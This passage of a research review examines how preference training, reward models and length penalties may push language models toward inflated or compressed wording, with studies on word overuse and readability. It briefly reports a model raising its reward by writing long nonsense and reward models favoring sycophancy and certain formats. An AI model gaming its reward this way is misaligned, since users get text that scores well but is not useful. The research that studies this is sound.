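Four experts then compared the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simpler version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The judges had praised the structured analyses most for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the simpler version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

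Four people are too few to show that experts in general prefer the simpler version, so this isn't evidence of inversion. But their responses make it unlikely that experts share the judges' almost unanimous preference. The result may also depend on the readers being experts. A newcomer to hand surgery might side with the judges, because they could learn a good deal from an analysis that spells out what surgeons take for granted.

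Human readers and model judges of fiction favored the same stories, but the judges' preference was much stronger. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred stories by a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, 98.3 percent of the time, while people preferred them 58.0 percent of the time. Three of the five judges ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the panel's near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears.

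## How preference training changes wording

The judges of essays and stories scored existing text, so a preference for elaborate wording could affect only their scores. In preference training, such a preference also changes how a model writes. Even if it is too slight to notice in any one comparison, it can make the model habitually use elaborate wording with every user.

### From a slight preference to a habit

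Rearranging the usual formula for reward models, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts a preference into a difference in reward:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the share of comparisons that answer A wins. In the training labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the answer with jargon won 54.4 percent of the time when the other answer had none. That corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.176.

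Developers train the writing model to earn high rewards, but they usually also penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. Otherwise it can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed, multiplied by a number β that sets its weight. Suppose the starting model chooses wording A with probability q, and the trained model chooses it with probability p. Training then looks for the p that maximizes

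p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first two terms are the average reward, and the rest is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

For whole answers, Clark and colleagues give the general form,

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and p*(y) is the probability after ideal training.

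Because the reward difference is divided by β, a light penalty (small β) turns a slight preference in the reward into a stronger one in the trained model. The table shows how often the trained model would choose the jargon wording if the reward difference were 0.176.

| β | Jargon starts at 50% | Jargon starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 39% |
| 0.04 | 99% | 90% |

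If the starting model uses jargon and plain wording equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model uses jargon exactly as often as the labelers chose it. With β at 0.1, it uses jargon about 85% of the time. The labelers' preference is the same in both cases and the reward model matches it exactly, so the increase comes entirely from how strongly training optimizes for the reward.

### What the calculation assumes

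The table assumes that the reward model learned the 54.4 percent preference as a preference for jargon itself. The reward models trained on these labels apparently didn't, since they chose jargon in only 47.5 percent of the matched pairs. The calculation therefore shows only what such labels could produce.

It also assumes the same reward difference in every text. Suppose a reward model scores jargon 0.3 higher than plain wording in technical answers and 0.3 lower in everyday ones. A test on an even mixture of the two would show no overall preference. But if a model started with jargon in half of each kind of answer and was trained on these scores with β at 0.1, it would end up using jargon in 95 percent of technical answers and 5 percent of everyday ones. A skew close to 50 percent therefore doesn't guarantee that training on a reward model's scores will leave wording unchanged.

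Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, which makes the shift smaller. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The figures in the table can't be applied to a particular chatbot unless its developer publishes both β and the reward scale.

Still, amplification does happen, at least with formatting. Zhang and colleagues took preference data free of format bias and added biased examples, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. The resulting reward model scored certain formats substantially higher, and the models trained on its scores used those formats more.

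### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT picked up odd words in much this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and later models used them even more.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response, on average, as other responses. During training, a separate reward encouraged the playful Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problems.

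Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were rewarded for mentioning creatures. More importantly, the habit spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of the material that developers reuse in training, so the next model could learn the habit from it.

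The "goblin" case shows that a reward intended for one quality can promote particular words, even in settings where the developer never applied that reward. A reward for sounding expert could promote technical terms in the same way, although "goblin" itself isn't a complex word and some users may have enjoyed it.

### Words that became more common after training

In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward of Florida State University identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that language models overuse in scientific writing. They looked for a similar cause of this overuse and found no evidence that model architecture, algorithms or training data explained it. They then compared a model trained on human preferences with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. The preference-trained model assigned higher probability to abstracts containing the words.

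*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 were given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue. One was the base version, and the other was the "instruct" version, which had further training that included human preferences. The instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. That is an increase of more than 8,000 percent, but the percentage is less meaningful than it looks because the base version used the word only about once in the whole collection. The same method also picked out "radar" and "theanine", which probably just reflect the topics of a few abstracts. The general pattern is still convincing, because the instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those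 significantly more than the human authors did.

Not every overused word comes from the later training. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, repeated the comparison with six families of models and 42,000 abstracts. They took a stretch of 50 tokens from each continuation and counted how many stretches contained a given word. Their score for the effect of later training is

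min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H),

where I, B and H are the shares for the instruct model, the base model and the human authors. If a word appears in 10 percent of human stretches, 12 percent of base stretches and 20 percent of instruct stretches, the score is min(10, 8) − 2, or 6 points. The formula subtracts any overuse that was already present in the base model.

The share of passages containing "suggest" was 9.3 percentage points higher for the instruct models than for the human authors, but the base models also exceeded the human authors by 9.6 points, so the later training can't explain the overuse. The instruct models overused "furthermore" by 7.7 points, and 7.5 of those points arose after the base stage.

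The lists contain a small example of longer words replacing a plain one. The base models overused "also" by 9.4 points. The instruct models overused it by 4.4 points or less, but they overused "furthermore" and "additionally" by more than 7 points each. Any reader knows all three words, so the longer ones barely affect understanding, but they rarely add anything.

Juzek and colleagues found that instruct models were closer to human usage overall than base models in five of the six families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the instruct models were further from human usage in four of the six. Even so, most of the words at the top of their lists are ordinary, such as "these", "research" and "study", and they conclude that models exaggerate wording that was already typical of science. This is stronger evidence that the models' vocabulary became narrower than that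 it became harder.

The researchers also had every model pick its single most probable next token. A model following that rule always chooses a word that is even slightly more probable than its synonym, so the figures may exaggerate how often the models would use these words in normal operation. The score for later training covers all training after the base stage, including training to follow instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

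*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that human feedback is probably the main reason models overuse epanorthosis, a rhetorical figure in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is an inference, because it compares human text with text from instruction-trained models but includes no base models.

### Whether labelers prefer the overused words

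If human labelers like these words, a reward model that favors them is working as its developers intended. Juzek and Ward tested whether people do like them by imitating the labeling process. They had Llama's instruct model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs in which one version had many more of the words that the model favored. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words. They left out "delve" and the other notorious words, in case readers had already come to dislike them.

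The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies hire many of their labelers. Nine in ten lived in Africa, and the average age was 30. After the researchers excluded people who had answered too quickly or failed attention checks, 4,039 choices remained. Readers chose the version with more of the favored words in 52.4 percent of them.

Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats every choice as independent, though each reader made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between pairs, but they report a test of whether the preference differs from zero, not from 50 percent, which would mean no preference. The model's published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6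 points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 55 percent, a range that includes no preference.

If the 52.4 percent figure is right, the reward difference would be 0.096. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to produce either option before training would produce the preferred one 72 percent of the time afterward. But the readers chose between whole abstracts that differed in many words, so the reward for any single word would be smaller. Training a model on these choices would have shown whether the preference is large enough to matter, but Juzek and Ward didn't do this.

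Readers may have disliked "nuanced", one of the favored words. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", readers chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data. If the result holds up, labelers can't be the source of the increase in "nuanced", which was the largest for any word.

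There are reasons beyond this one experiment to blame the labelers, or at least not to blame the reward model alone. Labelers and users are different people, and Juzek and Ward point out that most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. Labelers also tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so models may have sped up a normal change in the language. Or the task may be responsible, because someone skimming two unfamiliar medical abstracts may take certain words as a sign of quality but might not like them when reading in their own time. The experiment can't separate the effects of age, location and task, and the researchers say that nobody has substantiated the popular theory that the words come from African dialects of English.

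This argument is strong for mildly formal words. The American students in Nath's study also thought slightly formal messages came from more competent people, so it's unsurprising if a labeler prefers "underscore" to "show". The argument is much weaker for hard technical terms, which British and American readers clearly disliked in matched pairs.

Even when labelers like a word, their choices don't show that they want it everywhere. Someone who picks the abstract with "underscore" 52 times out of 100 has expressed almost no preference, and might well object to a model that writes "underscore" in every abstract. Labelers compare two answers at a time, so they don't see how often the model repeats a word across many answers. Training can therefore give the model a habit that none of the labelers would have chosen, even if their labels are sincere and the reward model is accurate.

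### Rewards for length and penalties for length

Complex wording may also have a cause other than judges' preferences. For example, human feedback doesn't easily explain compressed phrases with stacked nouns and missing words. Clark and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback rewards longer outputs. That could explain padding, but it should discourage compression.

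Clark and colleagues propose that compressed prose comes from a different kind of training, in which a program checks whether the model solved a mathematics or coding problem, but not whether a person could follow the solution. If training also pushes the model to use fewer tokens, the model may learn to drop anything the solution doesn't need, including words that help readers.

They tested part of this idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was

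R = c × f − λ × tokens,

where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if it doesn't, f is 1 if the sentence is properly formatted, and λ is the penalty per token. Fixed rules checked both conditions. Most of the events allowed a shorter and a longer version, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", and both earned full marks for correctness.

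The formula for the optimum also applies here, with the saving in tokens replacing the labelers' preference. If β is 0.04 and the two versions start out equally likely, a penalty of 0.01 for one extra token should raise the share of the shorter version to 56 percent, and a penalty of 0.1 should raise it to 92 percent. In the experiment, the preference for shorter versions did rise gradually with λ when β was 0.04.

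When the researchers removed the penalty for drifting by setting β to zero, there was no such optimum. In every run with a length penalty, the model then almost always favored the shorter version by the end of training. For the two constructions with an optional "that", the shorter version's share was above 98 percent even at the smallest length penalty. This clearly differs from human writing, in which people choose between the two versions by context.

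In the runs with neither penalty, the preference for the shorter version ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the random seed. Training without a penalty for drifting was enough to produce extreme habits, and the length penalty determined their direction. An odd habit in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that anything rewarded it.

The preference for brevity carried over to some constructions that the model hadn't been trained on. The model also dropped "that" from phrases such as "so that" and "sure that", with or without the penalty for drifting. The preference mostly didn't carry over to less similar constructions. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", but only without the penalty (β = 0). Its use of passives didn't change, and neither did its choice between "to" and "in order to". The last dissimilar pair, "all the cookies" and "all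 of the cookies", was a weak test because the model already preferred the shorter version before training.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can unintentionally change grammar, but weaker evidence about why chatbots are hard to read. The model was tiny by current standards, its sentences were simple, with phrases like "the book the professor wrote", and no people read them.

A length penalty also explains some kinds of complexity better than others. It should encourage dense phrasing and technical terms that replace a phrase, as "hypertension" replaces "high blood pressure". But models split many rare words into several tokens, so a term like "adipocyte" may take more tokens than "fat cell". If a chatbot writes "utilize" for "use", a bias toward such words in its reward or training text is a more likely cause than the length penalty.

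### Retraining the reward model

The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the training data for pairs in which neither answer contained jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer with jargon, so the jargon answer loses in every new pair. They retrained the reward models on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

The retrained models disagreed with the human majority 17.1 percentage points less often than before on the matched pairs that people had judged, though the margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 31 points. The models' preference for the jargon version fell by 25.8 points, to nearly the same level as people's. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

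After retraining, the models chose jargon about as often as readers did, but they still weren't good at predicting which version readers would choose in a given pair. They had disagreed with readers on more than half of the pairs before retraining, so they still disagreed on at least a third afterwards. Always choosing the plain version would have been wrong on only a fifth.

The same method was less successful with other features. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, which could be chance. For list formatting and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly, because the reward models had favored these features no more than people did, and retraining pushed that preference too low.

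Overcorrection is a risk with jargon too, and amplification makes it worse. Readers chose the jargon version 20.9 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −1.33. With β at 0.1, a writer that started out using jargon half the time would end up using it about once in 600,000 times. That would suit most people asking about exercise, but not a computer scientist who needs the term "NP-hard". A reward model for general use has to learn which questions call for technical terms, and it can't learn that from training pairs in which jargon always loses.

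This remedy is the best supported because human readers supplied the votes for its test. But they judged existing text. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so it isn't known how much plainer that model's prose would be, or whether readers would prefer it.

Removing the unwanted data is simpler. To reduce the goblin mentions, OpenAI filtered out training examples with creature words and removed the reward that had favored those words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found, so OpenAI's coding assistant needed an explicit instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. Filtering is harder when the unwanted feature is common. Zhang and colleagues found that filtering out biased pairs discarded a substantial part of the preference data and made the resulting model less capable.

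### Rewarding an even flow of information

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) builds ease of reading into training. It draws on a psycholinguistic theory that people prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence because sudden jumps are hard to process. An optional "that" can help by signaling that a new clause is coming. A length penalty removes such words, so this method should have the opposite effect.

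Their measure of local unevenness compares each token's surprisal with that of its neighbors. For three tokens in a row with surprisals a, b and c, it is roughly the absolute value of a + c − 2b. Surprisals of 2, 2 and 2 give zero, while 1, 5 and 1 give 8. The reward is

β × [α × overall spread − (1 − α) × average local unevenness],

where β here only sets the scale of the reward, and α was 0.25 in the best version. The reward favors a smooth flow from word to word but lets the density vary over the whole answer, since a greeting naturally carries less information than an explanation.

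In an earlier version, Li and Xu rewarded only an even flow of information across the whole answer, a plausible measure of readability. One model's average answer grew from 1,500 to 7,221 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 19.2 to 5.4 percent. The researchers suspect that the model learned to raise its reward by writing long nonsense, which has a very even flow of information.

The final version performed about as well as SimPO, an established method of preference training, scoring higher on some benchmarks and lower on others, mostly by small margins. On sentences from recorded telephone conversations, it was also slightly better at including "that" where the word smooths the flow and omitting it elsewhere. It did so in 21.5 percent of the sentences, compared with 20.2 percent for SimPO and 17.8 percent for the model before training. All three figures are low, and the test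 uses each model's own probabilities to decide where "that" is needed.

Li and Xu used language models to judge the benchmark answers, and a reward model had labeled the training data, so the scores can't show that people find the new prose easier to read. A reading test with people would be especially useful because large models underestimate how hard rare words are, and prose that flows evenly by the model's measure may still be uneven for human readers.

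### Removing the style from a trained model

Developers can also edit the finished model instead of changing the rewards. Anand and colleagues compared the internal activations of aligned models, which had been through the later training, with those of their base versions. For each pair, they averaged each model's activations over generated text and took the difference as a direction. They then removed that direction from the aligned model's activations as it generated text, much as Fein and colleagues removed the direction for length from a reward model. The method needed only 25 example texts to find the direction, and no retraining.

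They measured the result with programs that detect AI-written text. Before the change, the detector Pangram flagged at least 95 percent of each aligned model's texts. The change lowered this rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of the eleven models, but by less than 10 points for three others. Removing random directions in four of the models lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points, so the effect was specific to the direction they had found.

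The edited models often wrote more directly, with less rhetorical structure and polish, but their text also lost some quality. A model judge rated the edited text below the aligned model's ordinary text for both fluency and relevance, though above the base model's. In a small check with 60 comparisons, people rated the edited text half a point less fluent than the ordinary text but equally relevant.

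This check doesn't show that the edited text was plainer. A detector responds to whatever distinguishes machine writing, which may have little to do with long or technical words. The human raters scored fluency, but their instructions allowed them to give full marks to dense, jargon-heavy prose, and they were not asked which version was easier to understand.

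## The wording of deployed models

If preference training had led models to use needlessly complex wording, their prose should contain longer, rarer and more technical words than people use for the same content, and the gap should be wider after that training than before it. Model prose differs from human writing in some of these ways, but the newest models' prose also has features that a judge's preference for long words wouldn't explain.

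### Wording linked to difficult reading

Clark and colleagues started from a common complaint that AI-generated text has recently become harder to understand. In September and October 2026, they collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including four of Anthropic's Claude models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The other five were small Llama and Olmo models. Twelve models held conversations on everyday subjects, such as learning the guitar at 40, with another model playing the user. The nine larger models also fixed bugs in public software projects and explained their changes. All 14 wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments.

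The researchers looked for six features that psycholinguists link to difficult reading. The examples come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers can't anticipate a combination they have never met |
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers must work out which nouns belong together |
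| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Readers first take "calendar" for a noun |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect a living thing to do the eating |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Eight words separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | Nothing signals that a new clause has begun |

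The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used rare word sequences and paired inanimate subjects with animate verbs more often than people did. In conversation, most of them also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

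These comparisons are weaker than they sound. The result for all nine models comes only from the essays, because the researchers had no human figures for those two features in chat or coding. An experienced adult writer might use both features more often than a schoolchild does. The results for conversation compare advice on subjects like renting a home with film dialogue, which is a different kind of talk.

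In a second comparison, the researchers kept the content nearly constant by translating each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This usually preserves the meaning but replaces unusual phrasing with something more common. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model probably had a more ordinary way to make the same point. In all three settings, rare word sequences were more common in the original text than in the translations for almost all the larger models. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were more common in the translations, which suggests that the models tend to omit the optional word.

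Translation would probably make distinctive human prose more ordinary too, though the researchers don't report testing this. But text from the small Llama models changed little, so the effect isn't the same for all machine-written text.

### Growth within one family, and a recent decline

The effects grew within the Olmo family from the base model to the instruction-tuned version and then to the reasoning version. The instruction-tuned version stayed close to the students' essays in its word sequences and verbs, while the reasoning version resembled the frontier models, so most of the change seems to appear in the reasoning version. However, this is only one family, and the reasoning version also ran with a different system prompt because its software discarded the intended one.

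The effects were smaller in the essays. Translation left dependency lengths unchanged or slightly longer, and it significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression in a way that a single essay doesn't.

More capable models don't have to write this way. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight of them, the two models' 95 percent intervals did not overlap.

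Less formal measurements also show a change. 杨's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) describes a test by the model-comparison site Arena in which the average sentence fell from 12.14 words with Opus 5 to 10.03 with Opus 5.5, while the average answer grew from 453 to 481 words. Both changes would be expected if the prose became less compressed. *AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that Claude's word choice has moved closer to that of human writers, while GPT-6 Astra's has moved further away. Graphite's measure of the difference from human word use fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, according to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

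None of these comparisons tested whether readers understood the text. Clark and colleagues counted features that had made other texts hard to read in earlier experiments, but people who read such phrasing every day may have little trouble with it.

### Nouns and inflated words

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), an earlier study, gives clearer evidence about vocabulary. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of English texts, from podcasts and television scripts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with what the human author had written next.

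GPT-4o used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. One sentence from an instruction-tuned Llama model has four, including "deforestation" and "consumption". GPT-4o also used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts and "amidst" in 27 percent. Most readers know these words, but they seem too ornate for a news story or an academic paper.

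Model size had little effect on these habits, but post-training had a large effect. The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions moved towards the noun-heavy style of GPT-4o. Anand and colleagues found a similar shift when they gave base and post-trained models the same openings and matched the outputs for length. The post-trained models' outputs shared shorter stretches of text with a large collection of mostly human writing.

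### What models do to people's own writing

The same habits appear when people ask models to edit their work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, then compared the models' revisions with the students' revisions.

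When students revised drafts, they usually changed the share of each part of speech by less than 5 percent. Models asked for a general revision used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives and 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns than the drafts. Models asked for only minimal edits changed the wording almost as much, using 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns.

One student wrote that people are always looking for the "next thing" in technology. A model asked to expand the essay wrote that "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries", which replaces "people" with an abstract noun as the subject. Another student wrote that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons". The model was told to correct only grammar, but it changed these words to "benefits" and "drawbacks" and swapped their positions, which reversed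 the student's point.

The researchers also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may already have differed from the others. Their answers at least show that people can notice a change in style and still accept it.

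### Whether readers mind

Readers sometimes prefer model prose even when it has harder words. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues compared professional fact-checks of false health claims with versions by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models' articles scored as harder to read overall on two readability formulas. The researchers showed 99 American adults pairs of articles of similar length, without mentioning AI. In 62 percent of the 495 responses, readers thought the model's article used clearer language.

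Readers' comments suggest why. They liked articles that gave the main point first and left out side issues, and they found some of the human-written ones scattered or angry. Good organization could easily outweigh a few long words, so the result doesn't show that readers liked the long words.

The researchers also report that readers were more likely to find a model's article clearer when it was easier to read than its human counterpart. That would fit fluency theory, but the evidence is weak. Their regression included both readability formulas, which measure nearly the same thing. One formula's coefficient had the expected sign and was barely significant, while the other's had the opposite sign and was not significant.

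Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found much the same preference among experts. They had GPT-3.5 polish passages from language technology papers, using prompts that researchers commonly use. The polished versions had longer words and words that people learn later in life. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs and on average rated the polished versions clearer, by 0.44 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between versions. The prompts often asked for clarity, and the model could have fixed grammar and awkward sentences, so the study doesn't test needless complexity either.

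The same paper found that after ChatGPT's release, authors in the field used "utilize" and "subsequently" more and "use" and "then" less. Long general words similarly became more common in ICLR abstracts. When GPT-3.5 edited older passages, it changed many of the same general words, so models probably caused part of the shift.

The effect of a model's wording on reading speed is small and hard to interpret. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without adding or omitting facts. The average word length rose from 4.95 to 5.25 letters, and the words became rarer. A program trained on recordings of people's eye movements predicted that readers would spend 1.57 percent longer on each word, but 1.19 percent less time on the whole article because the rewrites were shorter.

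The average reading time per word can rise without any word becoming harder to read. In an invented example, a sentence has eight content words that take 260 milliseconds each and four short words, such as "the" and "that", that take 170 each. The average is 230 milliseconds. Removing two of the short words raises it to 242, though the remaining words take as long as before. This could explain part of the researchers' finding that the more a rewrite shortened an article, the more the predicted time per word rose. The example ignores the possibility that a missing "that" slows the reader down.

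Nobody timed readers on these articles, and the program was trained only on human prose. On new human texts, its predictions were typically off by 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the average difference between the articles and their rewrites. Averaging over hundreds of articles reduces random errors, but it would not correct a consistent error in the predictions for machine prose.

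### Two complaints and their likely causes

People who dislike model prose may be complaining about different things. Some object to inflated vocabulary, such as "utilize" for "use" or "tapestry" in a news story. Others object to phrases that pack a complicated relationship into a few words.

Programmers have nicknamed the compressed style of Claude and other coding agents "Claudish". In an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng gives "gated on" and "load-bearing" as typical expressions. He has built a tool that translates them. Many of the terms were already used in some technical field, but few people know the vocabulary of all those fields. Deng says the style becomes easy to understand with practice, and he has started using some of the expressions in conversation.

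A judge or a group of labelers that prefers formal words would encourage inflated vocabulary. A length penalty is a poor explanation for it, since replacing "use" with "utilize" doesn't reduce the word count.

A judge's preference for probable text could contribute a little. Cekini and colleagues' rewrites had longer and rarer words but were more predictable to a small language model, with an average surprisal of 2.76 per token, down from 2.95. Part of that drop may come from long words that split into several tokens, since the later pieces are easy to predict. Even the full drop would raise the chance of choosing the rewrite from 50 to only about 51 percent, at the rate implied by Awuni and colleagues' experiment with judges from different model families.

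Compressed phrasing is much more consistent with pressure to save tokens. "Calendar it" is three words shorter than "put it on your calendar", and Clark and colleagues' length-penalty experiment produced similar savings. The Olmo results are also consistent with this pressure, because the compressed features were strongest in the reasoning version, and developers often train reasoning models on automatically checked problems.

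Either cause could encourage stacked nouns, however, because they save words and sound technical. Saving tokens doesn't explain "the whole conversation is eating its own tail", which is longer than "we're talking in circles". A reward for lively writing might explain it, as it did ChatGPT's goblins. Preference training could also produce compressed prose. If developers correct a judge for length but it still rewards information, the easiest way for a model to score higher is to fit more information into the same space.

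### Why finished models can't settle the cause

The formula for ideal preference training shows why it is so hard to work backwards from a model's prose. Suppose a base model leaves out an optional "that" half the time, and the finished model leaves it out 80 percent of the time. If two rewards affected this choice, then

ln(0.8/0.2) = (judge's preference + saving from the length penalty) / β.

The left side is about 1.39, so with β at 0.1, the two rewards must add up to 0.139. All of that could come from the judge, or all of it from the length penalty. The judge could even score the version with "that" higher by 0.061 while the penalty favors the shorter one by 0.2. All three combinations produce exactly the same prose, but in the third, the judge's reward discourages the habit that a critic might blame on the judge.

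Outsiders usually don't know β or the rewards, and for closed models they can't examine the base version either. Reinhart and colleagues could trace the noun-heavy style in Llama only as far as instruction tuning, because the developers hadn't published the details of that training. A model can also pick up a habit by imitating examples that an earlier model wrote, in which case its own rewards may not have caused it. OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had access to the rewards and training data.

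A direct test would be to train copies of one base model with a single reward changed, then compare their prose. Clark and colleagues did this for length with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they say studying frontier models this way during training isn't feasible at scale.
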